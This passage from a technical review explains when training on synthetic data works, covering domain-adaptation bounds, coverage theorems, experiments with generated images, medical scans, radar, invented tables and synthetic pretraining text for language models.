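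To apply the bound to the tumour example, suppose there are only two possible models, one that follows the visible outline (cue A) and one that follows the generator's trace (cue B). The model that follows B has an error of 1 per cent on the training collection. The two models disagree on 10.8 per cent of that collection and on 50 per cent of real patients, for whom B is random. The difference, 39.2 per cent, is ½*d*. The best joint model follows A and has an error of 10 per cent on each kind of data, so *λ*, the sum of the two errors, is 20 per cent. The bound on the real error of the model that follows B is therefore 1 + 39.2 + 20 = 60.2 per cent, and its actual error is 50 per cent.

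The sampling term arises because developers have to estimate *d* from a finite number of examples. It is

4 √[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples of each kind, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. With *v* = 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and 100,000 examples of each kind, this term alone is nearly 2. An error can't exceed 1, so for modern networks the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a calculation.

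Estimating *d* doesn't require labels, but estimating *λ* does, because *λ* includes an error on real data. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence with the two-sample classifier test. If the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two kinds of data, is *e*, the divergence is 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. The bound includes half the divergence, so perfect separation adds 1 and the bound permits any error rate, though the actual error may still be low. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the bound "loose" when a classifier can easily tell the two kinds of data apart.

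*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that a measure of the distance between real and synthetic data seems unavoidable in bounds of this type. The penalty is smaller when developers use synthetic data alongside real data instead of in place of it. Ben-David and colleagues show that if labelled real data gets a share *α* of the training weight, the weighted error differs from the real error by at most (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*). Giving half the weight to real data halves the penalty, but it also makes the model more likely to overfit to the real examples if there are few of them.

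### Full, partial and no coverage

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, by Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, assumes correct labels and analyzes excess error under full, partial and no coverage. Excess error is a model's error minus the lowest error any model could achieve.

With full coverage and a density ratio of at most *w*, training on synthetic data works much like training on real data. The limit on excess error falls at the same rate as the number of examples grows, but it is √*w* times higher. A ratio of 4 therefore doubles the limit, and because the limit falls slowly, keeping the same guarantee could take up to 16 times as many examples. This is probably too pessimistic for the line example, where a quarter of the synthetic cases fall in the real range.

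The researchers tested this with points in a plane. Real points came from a ring, and synthetic points came from a disk that contained the ring. Small networks trained on either kind improved at similar rates over 100 repetitions. Results varied more with small synthetic sets, because few synthetic points landed in some parts of the ring. The researchers therefore advise developers to use many more synthetic examples than they would real ones.

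When the synthetic data covers only some of the real cases, the result depends on how flexible the models are. If they can approximate any rule, there is a model that is nearly perfect on the synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the uncovered real cases. When the synthetic data covers no real cases, the same holds for all of them.

This remains true even if the synthetic data is extremely close to the real data in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. Suppose every pixel has an even brightness value in the real images and an odd one in the synthetic images. Moving each pixel by one level out of 256 would turn one set into the other, and nobody could see the change. But the two sets share no images, and a flexible model could answer correctly on the synthetic images, where the values are odd, and wrongly on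 the real ones.

The two generators on the line illustrate the same point. In the table, ½*d* applies to models flexible enough to give different predictions from one another on any part of the line.

| | Synthetic data from 0 to 4 | Synthetic data from 0 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from real data | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ½*d* | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Largest density ratio | 4 | infinite |
| Highest real error with no synthetic error | 0% | 20% |
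| Highest real error with 1% synthetic error | 4% | 20.8% |

The data with the gap scores better on both distances, but only the other data allows a developer to reduce the real error to zero. A developer who used either distance to choose a generator would therefore choose the wrong one.

These are worst cases. Odunlami and colleagues also measured typical error, and their results show that the location of a gap can matter more than its size. They started with identical disks of real and synthetic points, divided into two classes by a straight line, and gradually moved the synthetic disk away. When they moved it across the dividing line, one class disappeared from the training data and the error jumped almost at once to the level of guessing. Near the jump, some networks still did as well as possible while others did no better than guessing. When they moved the disk along the line, both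 classes stayed in the training data, and the typical error stayed well below guessing even with no overlap, though it varied widely between runs.

### Limiting how fast a model's output can change

The worst-case models have to switch abruptly from right answers to wrong ones between neighbouring inputs. Odunlami and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how much a model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. They also assume a similar limit on the true log-odds of the label, so the right answer can't switch abruptly either.

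A model that answers "yes" when its score is positive can change its answer only where the score crosses zero. Suppose the synthetic data stops at 0.8, where the model correctly gives a score of 2, and the score can change by at most 20 per unit. It can't reach zero before 0.9. If the true log-odds at 0.8 are 3 and can change by at most 15 per unit, the right answer can't change before 1. The model must therefore be right up to 0.9, so in the gap between 0.8 and 1 it can be wrong on at most 10 per cent of all real cases, down from 20. If its score could change by only 10 per unit, it would be right across the whole gap.

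The general theorem draws a safe zone of this kind around every synthetic case the model gets right. The excess error on real data is at most the chance that a real case falls outside all the zones. This bound works even when no real case coincides with a synthetic one, and it is close to the practical idea that coverage means having synthetic examples nearby. A small Wasserstein distance also becomes informative again, because the paper proves a second bound whose penalty depends on that distance multiplied by the limits on change.

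For images, the zones may be tiny. Ilyas and colleagues changed a classifier's answer by altering photographs too slightly to notice, so an ordinary network's output can change very fast as the image changes. A developer can impose a lower cap on this rate during training, but a model whose output changes too slowly may not fit the task. Nobody knows how fast the true log-odds change for photographs of animals.

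### Experiments with recreated images

To test the theory on images, the researchers took 10,400 photographs from ImageNet, 1,300 each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and image generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set, while the slower HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 images. Together, the generators produced 32,200 synthetic images with roughly the same content as the real ones.

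A classifier built on V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet, separated real from synthetic images almost perfectly for every generator, even though many of the synthetic images looked photorealistic. The researchers then built a deliberately bad classifier by training it on synthetic images with the right labels and real images with inverted labels. It misclassified 0.5 per cent of synthetic images and 99.25 per cent of real ones, so a test on synthetic data alone would have missed the failure.

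Ordinary training gave a very different result. The researchers trained 90 networks of 14 types on synthetic images alone and tested them on held-out synthetic and real images. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, with an *r*² of 0.92, meaning that a linear fit based on synthetic error accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in real error.

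The correlation is good evidence that the worst case is rare, but it reveals little about the size of the real error. If every network's real error were five times its synthetic error, *r*² would still be 1. The networks also ranged from very simple designs to modern ones, and some of the correlation may come from weak designs that do badly on everything. Choosing between two good networks by synthetic error alone would be riskier than the correlation suggests.

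### Whether easy separation shows missing coverage

Odunlami and colleagues take the near-perfect separation as evidence that the generators mostly fail to cover the real images. The mathematical link is exact only for a perfect classifier, which exists if and only if the real and synthetic data have essentially no inputs in common. They call their classifier a proxy because it was slightly short of perfect.

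A classifier can separate real from synthetic cases almost perfectly even when the synthetic data cover every real case. If real cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and synthetic ones from 0 to 100, the rule "below 1 means real" is right for all real cases and 99 per cent of synthetic ones. High accuracy does, however, imply a large density ratio. The inverted-label classifier was wrong on 99.25 per cent of real images and 0.5 per cent of synthetic ones, so if those figures hold beyond the test images, the ratio must reach about 200 somewhere. With a ratio of 200, an error of 0.5 per cent on synthetic data guarantees nothing about the error on real data. For a guarantee, very thin coverage is therefore little better in practice than missing coverage.

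What the classifier detected matters more. ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, so the classifier may have used file format or image size, as the detectors trained on GenImage did. The paper uses the descriptions to match the images' content, but does not report equalising the file formats or the amount of resizing before the separation test. It mentions an input size of 224 by 224 pixels for the 90 networks, but *BIAS-ID* (2026) cites evidence that shrinking images of different original sizes to one size leaves its own cue.

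Grommelt and colleagues showed how strong the format cue can be by testing a detector trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed Midjourney images. The detector classified as generated about a fifth of the losslessly stored photographs of real faces. After light JPEG compression it misclassified only 5 per cent, and after heavy compression none, so compression alone changed the results. Detectors also tended to do worse on real photographs whose size matched the generator's output.

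Real and generated images can differ in their compression settings even when all of them are saved as JPEGs. In a dataset examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the sampled real and generated images were all JPEGs, but each group had its own settings, so a program could separate them by reading only the file header. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that a detector's high accuracy may come from how researchers collected the images.

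Some difference probably remains after these corrections. When Grommelt and colleagues equalised compression and size in the training data, detectors based on ResNet-50 still averaged 82.7 per cent accuracy across eight generators, although each detector had trained on images from only one. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) re-encoded real and generated images in the same way and tested four detection methods that need no training. Their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 for the generator GLIDE and from 0.53 to 0.84 for Midjourney. Those generators are older than the four in the ImageNet experiment, so the figures don't show how easily the newer images could be distinguished from real ones.

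A stricter control is to pass each real photograph through part of a generator, so that the copy has the same content and size. But *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found that such copies tend to have more fine detail than the originals, possibly because the generator restores what JPEG compression removed.

The inverted-label classifier doesn't resolve the question, because it could have used the same file-format cue to determine when to give a wrong answer. If the format is the main difference, the theorems still apply to the current files, since the model receives pixels that never occur in real data, but a developer could fix that by saving all the images in the same way. Changing the format wouldn't help if the generator never draws a bear from behind. The separation test alone doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

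### Why the worst case does not arise in ordinary training

The inverted-label classifier was wrong about real images because the researchers inverted the labels of the real images in its training set. It could reduce its penalty by recognising real images and reversing its answer. When every training image is synthetic and correctly labelled, whether an image is real or synthetic can't help predict its label, so a rule that reverses its answer on real images fits the set no better than one that doesn't.

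The reversing rule is also more complicated, since it needs everything the ordinary rule needs plus a way to recognise real images. The ideal learner in Marty and colleagues' compression model would therefore never choose it. Simplicity bias would help networks here, although it hurt them in Shah and colleagues' tests. Odunlami and colleagues likewise attribute the correlation between the two errors to the built-in biases of neural networks, but they consider it an open question why typical results are so much better than the worst case.

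The protection disappears when an example's source predicts its label, as it did in Wimmer and colleagues' mixed sets of security labels. It also doesn't extend to ordinary gaps in coverage. Nothing in the experiment with moving disks pushed the networks to reverse their answers, but their accuracy still fell to chance when one class was removed from the training data.

Nobody can calculate the density ratio for photographs, so in practice a developer can't work out the real error from the theorems or the correlation. The developer can instead estimate it by testing the model on a modest number of labelled real images. If the model gets 5 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen real images wrong, its true error in that setting is very likely between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, whatever the generator left out.

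## Results with images, scans, radar and tables

A generator can leave out kinds of cases that occur in reality, or include them all but get their fine detail wrong. Both faults lower the trained model's accuracy on real data, but they need different remedies. In recent experiments, missing cases seem to have caused most of the loss in accuracy with photographs, while wrong detail seems to have caused most of it with radar.

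### Newer image generators as sources of training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares thirteen text-to-image generators from 2022 to 2025. The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes at random and 500 photographs of each, for a real training set of 100,000 images. Each generator produced a synthetic set of the same size from prompts containing only the class name, such as "goldfish". The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on 10,000 other real photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the real set and eight of the generators.

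| Source of training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
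| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The paper doesn't state the prompt type next to these figures, but they almost certainly come from the class-name images, which the researchers also used for the other tasks in the same table.

The network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures learned to classify new pictures from Qwen-Image almost perfectly, but it misclassified nine out of ten photographs. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain these failures, because networks trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic images fairly well, so most of the images evidently showed what the prompt named.

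None of the twelve later generators matched the oldest one, but the decline over time was less consistent than the researchers describe. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older models, and Lumina 2.0 did better than Flux-dev. Some of the worst results also came from fast versions that generate an image in four steps instead of 50, such as the 2023 model SDXL-Turbo at 10.3 per cent.

Generators that followed prompts more accurately tended to produce worse training sets, probably because their images were less varied. A prompt such as "goldfish" specifies only the subject, and newer generators often produce one large object in the middle of the picture with a plain or blurred background. Each image fits the prompt, but together they show only a small part of what people photograph.

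The pattern was similar when the researchers trained networks to draw boxes around objects or trace their outlines. On a standard 100-point score for drawing boxes, networks trained on real photographs scored 20.2, those trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 11.9, and those trained on Qwen-Image images scored 3.1. For outlines, the scores were 75.2, 49.3 and 12.6. These networks had already been trained on real ImageNet photographs before this training began.

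To encourage variety, the researchers used the same low guidance value for every generator. Guidance controls how strictly a generator follows its prompt, and that value may suit some generators better than others. The researchers also tested only publicly available generators, so the results may not apply to the best commercial ones.

### Missing variety and wrong texture

To find out what was wrong with the images, the researchers repeated the training with altered versions of the real and synthetic sets. In one version, they replaced each image with a depth map, which records how far each point appears to be from the camera and so keeps shapes but not texture. In another test, they used a network that hardly detects shapes, the small-patch network from the debate about texture bias.

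The researchers found that the synthetic-to-real gap was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and larger with small patches, as would be expected if the synthetic textures were faulty. They conclude that synthetic textures are part of the problem. This is reasonable, but depth maps also remove colour, so wrong colours could explain some of the difference.

They also filtered the images by frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad, gradual changes across an image, and a high-pass filter keeps fine detail. Networks trained on the broad changes in synthetic images did about as well, relative to real data, as networks trained on whole images. Networks trained on the fine detail did worse. The paper's methods section reverses the two terms, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain, but the results make sense only with the usual meanings.

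An experiment in the appendix helps to show how much the fine detail matters. The researchers compressed their real photographs, turned them back into pixels with the decoders of three generators, and trained on the results. This adds the decoders' errors without changing what the photographs show. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs that had not gone through a decoder. For the last two columns, the researchers filtered these photographs in the same way as the training images.

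| Training photographs | Whole image | Fine detail only | Broad changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 decoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through the Stable Diffusion XL decoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through the Flux decoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The decoders damage fine detail, but a network that sees whole images loses only 2 to 3 points as a result. The network lost 2.4 points with Flux's decoder, compared with 53.7 when it was trained on images that Flux-dev generated. The three decoders were also about equally harmful, so they can't explain why some generators did so much worse than others. The part of the generator that composes the picture may add texture errors of its own, but most of the loss probably has another cause.

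Coverage is the best candidate explanation for the differences in accuracy. The researchers measured it along with density, which is high when many synthetic images cluster around the same real ones. Sets with higher coverage and lower density gave better accuracy on real photographs. Many of the poor sets had high density. Others, including those from Stable Diffusion XL and 2.1, scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images were unlike real photographs.

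The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the foreground, the background and all visible objects, and used the descriptions as prompts. This raised coverage and accuracy on real photographs, most of all for the generators that had done badly with class names as prompts. It hardly improved the results for small patches or fine detail, so detailed prompts seem to fix the lack of variety but not the faulty textures.

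The number of different descriptions mattered too. In one test, the researchers used 100 descriptions per class and generated five images from each, instead of a new description for every image. Accuracy improved less as they added images, particularly with the generators that benefit most from descriptions, such as Qwen-Image. This is the same problem as with Ng's 20 car designs, but with descriptions in place of 3D models.

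This method requires a large collection of real photographs to describe, and training directly on those photographs gave 73 per cent. The researchers accept that the method is a best case and impractical for a fully synthetic dataset. Odunlami and colleagues also used descriptions of real photographs as prompts, so the strong correlation they found between synthetic and real error may not hold for images made from class names alone.

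### Replacing bone marrow images step by step

A generator trained on the right collection can do much better. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia* (Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) used one microscope image each from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, 51 patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia (a rare form of the disease) and 236 healthy bone marrow donors. The researchers trained a generator on these images, then trained classifiers to separate each pair of groups, replacing the real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10 per cent. They tested every classifier on real images from people who were not in its training set.

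| Synthetic share of training images | AML or donor | APL or donor | AML or APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% (0.996) | 97.2% (0.994) | 97.7% (0.992) |
| 50% | 97.9% (0.989) | 96.0% (0.998) | 95.9% (0.983) |
| 70% | 97.8% (0.988) | 86.2% (0.985) | 98.0% (0.970) |
| 100% | 97.2% (0.967) | 91.3% (0.994) | 97.7% (0.965) |

The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in parentheses. Eckardt and colleagues call the performance "remarkably stable" because AUROC stayed above 0.95 throughout, which is a little generous. For AML and donors, the chance of ranking a random pair in the wrong order rose about eightfold, from 0.4 per cent with real training images to 3.3 per cent with synthetic ones. This increase is hard to see in the accuracy figures, partly because the groups are so unequal. A classifier that always answered "AML" would be right about 96 per cent of the time on the study's mix of AML and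 APL patients.

The problem was different in the APL and donor results, where training only on synthetic images lowered accuracy by 6 points but left AUROC unchanged. The classifier still ranked the patients well, but its cutoff between the groups was apparently in the wrong place. A developer could correct the cutoff with a small number of labelled real images, without retraining the classifier.

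The synthetic images had flaws. Eight haematologists who tried to pick them out were right 63 per cent of the time, and one did much better than the others by looking for a fabric-like texture in the cell nuclei. The synthetic donor images also lacked megakaryocytes, which are large, sparse cells in healthy marrow. Neither flaw did much harm here. The researchers replaced the same share of images in every group, so synthetic origin did not predict the diagnosis. The classifiers could evidently recognise donors without megakaryocytes, although a model for counting cell types would need images of them.

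The study is weaker evidence for replacing real data than it first appears. According to the paper, the generator was trained on the full groups of patients, so its training data probably included the people in the test sets. All the donors also came from one centre, while the AML patients came from trials at many centres over more than twenty years. This resembles the COVID-19 collections in which each group came from its own source. Differences in the age or staining of the slides could help a model separate the groups, and a generator trained on those slides would reproduce those differences.

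Eckardt and colleagues also kept all the real images and added synthetic ones, doubling the training set. This raised accuracy for APL and donors from 94.2 to 97.1 per cent. But a classifier trained only on real images had already scored 97.2 per cent in the replacement experiment, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two supposedly similar runs on real images alone. The researchers report no improvement for AML and donors.

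### Varied layouts for object detection

Synthetic images are more clearly useful when a developer has very few real ones. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), Trabucco, Wani and colleagues trained object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image, using only 32 to 512 real images. They used four datasets, three of everyday objects and one of manufacturing defects, and tested on up to 1,024 other real images from each. They generated ten synthetic images for every real one and gave the real and synthetic images equal total weight in training.

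The researchers compared steering the generator with captions and with layouts. A caption describes a real image in words. A layout is a line drawing of the edges in a real image, which the generator fills in, so objects keep their positions and outlines. When both came from the few real training images, captions alone usually worked better. Pictures generated from the same drawing all have the same arrangement, while a caption lets the generator vary it.

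The result changed when the researchers took captions and layouts from a larger, separate pool of real images. Combining the two now gave the best detectors. The score for finding objects was 34 per cent higher on average than with real training images alone, and 84 per cent higher with only 32 real images. These gains are relative, so a 34 per cent gain would raise a score of 0.20 to about 0.27. Scores rose most for difficult classes.

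In another test, Trabucco and colleagues kept the number of synthetic images constant and drew the captions and layouts from progressively more real images. Accuracy rose as the sources became more varied, which is good evidence that variety rather than volume caused the gain. The result agrees with those for distinct descriptions in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, although the tasks and generators were different.

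However, the comparison with real data isn't quite fair, because the best method used a pool of extra real images that the ordinary detector never had. A separate, general-purpose detector drew the boxes on the synthetic images. A developer with that pool could have used the same detector to label the extra real images and trained on those. Trabucco and colleagues present the pool as a stand-in for better ways of inventing realistic layouts, which don't yet exist. They also chose the best version of each detector using the same images as for the final scores, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

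### Domain randomisation step by step

A developer can make the irrelevant properties of synthetic data unpredictable instead of realistic. *SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example, a network that labels the structures in brain scans and is designed to work across scanner settings. Ordinary networks for this task often fail when a hospital uses a different setting, because the same tissue can be dark in one type of scan and bright in another.

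The program starts with a map of a real person's brain that labels every point with its structure, such as the hippocampus. It bends and stretches the map at random. For each structure, it then picks a random brightness and amount of variation, and fills the structure with grey values to match. It also adds uneven shading, blurs the image and lowers the resolution, again by random amounts. The network has to recover the map from the finished image. The labels are exact because the program made the image from them.

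Many of these images look unlike any scan a hospital would produce. White matter might be black in one and almost white in the next, so the network can't identify structures by their brightness, but it can still use their shapes and relative positions. In tests on 5,000 real scans, the network worked across six scan types, including CT, and ten resolutions without further training.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, put the idea into an equation. Let *c* be the properties that simulated and real images share, *s* the properties that belong only to the simulation, and *y* the label. Randomising *s* is meant to leave the network with

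*p*(*c*, *y*) = ∫ *p*(*c*, *s*, *y*) d*s*,

which no longer contains *s*. The integral averages over every value of *s*, so only the relationship between the shared properties and the label remains. In practice, a developer has to decide which properties belong in *s* and can randomise only the ones they have thought of. Anything they miss can still become a shortcut, and anything they randomise by mistake is no longer available as a cue.

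Robots can learn from randomised shapes as well as randomised surfaces, as the one that practised on hundreds of different simulated doors did.

### Matched pairs of simulated and real radar images

In most comparisons of real and synthetic data, the synthetic set differs in both its cases and their fine detail, so the effects of the two faults are hard to separate. The SAMPLE radar collection largely avoids this problem by pairing real images with simulations of the same vehicle from the same angle. It contains 1,345 pairs, covering ten military vehicles. The simulator traces how radar waves bounce off a 3D model of the vehicle. It places every vehicle on the same kind of uniform rough surface, so the ground looks noticeably different from real ground.

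Kim and colleagues trained eight networks on 806 of the simulated images and tested them on 539 measured ones, taken from an angle one to three degrees steeper. The networks recognised between 36 and 79 per cent of the vehicles. The training set contained every vehicle and the angles differed little, so most of the lost accuracy must come from how the simulator renders the scene.

The researchers then randomised the simulated images. Their program describes the brightness values in each image with three bell curves, two mainly for the ground and the vehicle's shadow and one mainly for the vehicle. It adds random noise to the whole image. It then changes the averages of the first two curves by up to 60 per cent and their spread by up to 40 per cent, and adjusts the pixels to match, but does not change the vehicle's curve. When the researchers changed that curve substantially, accuracy fell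 because the bright points that identify the vehicle disappeared.

Each image had a 50 per cent chance of being randomised every time the network processed it. Partial randomisation can be enough, since in the hospital example the generator's trace became a weaker cue than the visible outline once the trace was random in about a fifth of the scans.

| Change to the simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images, lowest to highest of eight networks |
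|---|---|
| None | 36–79% |
| Strong noise | 56–86% |
| Noise and random contrast | 84–92% |
| Noise and random ground brightness | 88–95% |

All eight networks did best with the full method, but most of the improvement came from noise and contrast, which take a few lines of code. Kim and colleagues chose the amount of noise by trying five values. If they compared those values on the measured images, the final scores are slightly too high.

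In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, trained a ResNet on simulated images with similar random changes. It recognised 99.9 per cent of the simulated vehicles and 93.8 per cent of the measured ones, although each measured image had an exact simulated counterpart. When the researchers placed the measured vehicles on different real backgrounds, such as trees or buildings, accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent. The network was still using the ground, as networks trained on the real MSTAR images do.

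Accuracy on measured images fell from 93.8 to 70.1 per cent when a program removed the ground and kept only the vehicle and its shadow. The program had worked well on simulated images, but it also removed parts of the vehicle from some measured ones. A cleaning step can therefore create a new difference between synthetic and real data.

Jang and colleagues got better results by training the network itself to ignore the ground. They trained a second network to tell, from the first network's internal numbers, whether an image was an original simulation or a randomised copy, and penalised the first network whenever this was easy. They also trained the first network to locate the vehicle and its shadow. Accuracy on measured images rose to 96.7 per cent, with no measured images in the training set.

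### Choosing where to be realistic

Randomising everything that seems irrelevant is wasteful if only a few details confuse the model. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) looked for those details in infrared images of eight types of vehicle. The real training images showed the vehicles from two opposite directions, and the real test images showed them from directions at right angles to those. The researchers added the missing views using images from a video game engine, which raised the detection score from about 90 to 94.6 per cent.

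They then looked at which vehicles the detector confused and used heatmaps to find the parts responsible. A simple model explains what to do about them. With two classes, the best weight for a cue is proportional to

average strength of the cue in class 1 − average strength of the cue in class 2.

If a part looks distinctive in one class, making it more accurate or prominent in the synthetic images increases the difference between the classes, so the detector relies on it more. If a part looks alike in both classes, the developer can vary it or make it less realistic in one of them so that the detector relies on it less. Mital and colleagues made both kinds of change, and the score rose another 1.5 points, to 96.1 per cent.

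The gain is small, and part of it may not carry over to new images because the researchers made some of the heatmaps from test images. But the experiment shows why neither "more realistic" nor "less realistic" is good general advice. The same vehicle can need a more accurate engine grille and less accurate wheels, depending on which other vehicles the AI model has to distinguish it from.

### Learning about real tables from invented ones

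Synthetic training tables don't have to imitate any particular real dataset. TabPFN is a network that predicts a missing column in a table, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the other columns. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained the current design, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Nature, 2025), entirely on invented tables.

To make a table, a program draws a random causal model, which is a set of variables connected by arrows, where each variable depends on the ones with arrows leading to it. The program picks a random rule for each dependency, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It feeds random numbers into the first variables and passes the results along the arrows, adding noise at each step. Some of the variables become the columns of the table, and another becomes the answer to predict. The program repeats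 this millions of times with new causal models.

During training, TabPFN receives tables in which some rows have answers and others don't, and it has to fill in the missing answers. Each table follows a different rule, so memorising earlier rules helps little. To reduce its error, the network has to get better at working out a new rule from the rows it is given. A user can later give it a real table in the same form, and it fills in the answers without any change to its weights.

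TabPFN was tested on real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. This is the most convincing case of synthetic data replacing real data in training, because the tests covered dozens of real tables from different fields.

TabPFN still needs real data whenever someone uses it. Training on invented tables teaches it how to find a rule, but its only facts about the patients or houses come from the user's labelled rows. For coverage, the random causal models must include something similar to the process that produced the user's table, which is much easier than generating every kind of goldfish photograph.

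Tables invented by random models were enough on their own to train a strong model, but they lack regularities that real tables share. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), Garg, Ali and colleagues continued the model's training with a small, carefully chosen collection of large real tables, and its predictions improved on a benchmark of 29 other real datasets. This collection helped more than much broader but messier collections of tables from the web.

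### What the successful cases share

In each successful case, the developers varied the properties that differ in real use. They varied brightness and resolution for SynthSeg, the ground for the radar networks, and the arrangement of the scene for the object detectors. The image generators in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* produced as many images as the real training set contained, but when prompted with class names, they produced images that varied too little in the ways real photographs do.

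Synthetic data often had exact labels, but it could help without them. The brain scans, radar images and invented tables had exact labels because a program started with the answer and built the example around it. In the work of Trabucco and colleagues, another detector drew the boxes on the synthetic images. Some boxes were wrong, but the images still helped. Real images got half the weight in training, which probably limited the harm from the wrong boxes.

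These projects also relied on real data. SynthSeg's maps came from real brains, the bone marrow generator was trained on real slides, and the best layouts for object detection came from real photographs. In these cases, synthetic data extended a real collection or removed the need for one kind of real data.

All the developers tested on real data, but several may also have used their test images to choose a noise level, a version of the model or a change to a vehicle. A developer who adjusts the generator until the score on real test data improves needs a separate set of real examples, unused until the end, to measure how well the model works.

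## Results with text for language models

Before developers fine-tune a language model, they pretrain it to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. Most of this text has come from the web, but good web text is running short. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that recent quality filters discard 90 per cent of the web text they start with, which leaves too little for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. Many developers therefore have other language models write more. DatologyAI reports in *Eating the Rainbow* that it combined 10 trillion tokens of web text with more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models.

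### Four kinds of synthetic text

A generator that rephrases a web page takes its facts from the page and mostly adds new wording, though it can get facts wrong or leave them out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), pages rewritten as encyclopedia articles averaged 708 tokens, while the average document in the source collection had 1,243. A shorter version may state the same facts in fewer words or omit some of them.

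Question-and-answer text also starts from a web page, which the generator turns into questions with answers. This gives the new model practice in the kind of exchange people have with chatbots. *BeyondWeb* (2025), another DatologyAI publication, reports that only 2.7 per cent of web text is conversational and that adding more conversation helps, though the benefit soon levels off. If the generator answers its own question wrongly, the error enters the training data.

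The generator writes each chapter of an invented textbook from only a topic or an outline, using what it learned in its own training. This can add facts and explanations that the new model's web text lacks. But without a source page to constrain the text, the generator can make facts up and tends to repeat the same subjects and examples.

The last kind of synthetic text is a solution to a maths problem or a programming task. A second program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code on test cases, and discards the failures. The check adds information the generator didn't have about which of its attempts were right. An incomplete check lets errors into the training data.

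### More than a thousand models

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic comparison. The researchers trained over 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to generate three kinds of synthetic text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: pages rephrased in clear, encyclopedia-like English, pages turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters of about 450 tokens. They trained models on web text alone, on each synthetic kind alone, and on mixtures that were 33 or 67 per cent synthetic, and measured the loss on 15 other collections of English text.

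They described the results with the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each mixture. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training text grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A version for models of one size, fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 per cent.

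Neither rephrased pages nor questions and answers clearly beat web text when used alone, and textbooks alone did notably worse. Mixing in web text improved all three. Changing the synthetic share from 33 to 67 per cent hardly mattered for rephrased pages or for questions and answers. But with textbooks, the 33 per cent mixture overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while the 67 per cent mixture stayed behind it.

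At larger data budgets, a mixture with one third rephrased text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as web text to reach the same loss. This large saving can correspond to a small difference in loss, because the second term of the formula falls slowly as tokens increase. If *β* were 0.3, for example, halving that term would take ten times as many tokens. The web text was also unfiltered. Rephrasing with a prompt for clear, well-organised English cleans up bad pages, so a good filter might have produced some of the same gain.

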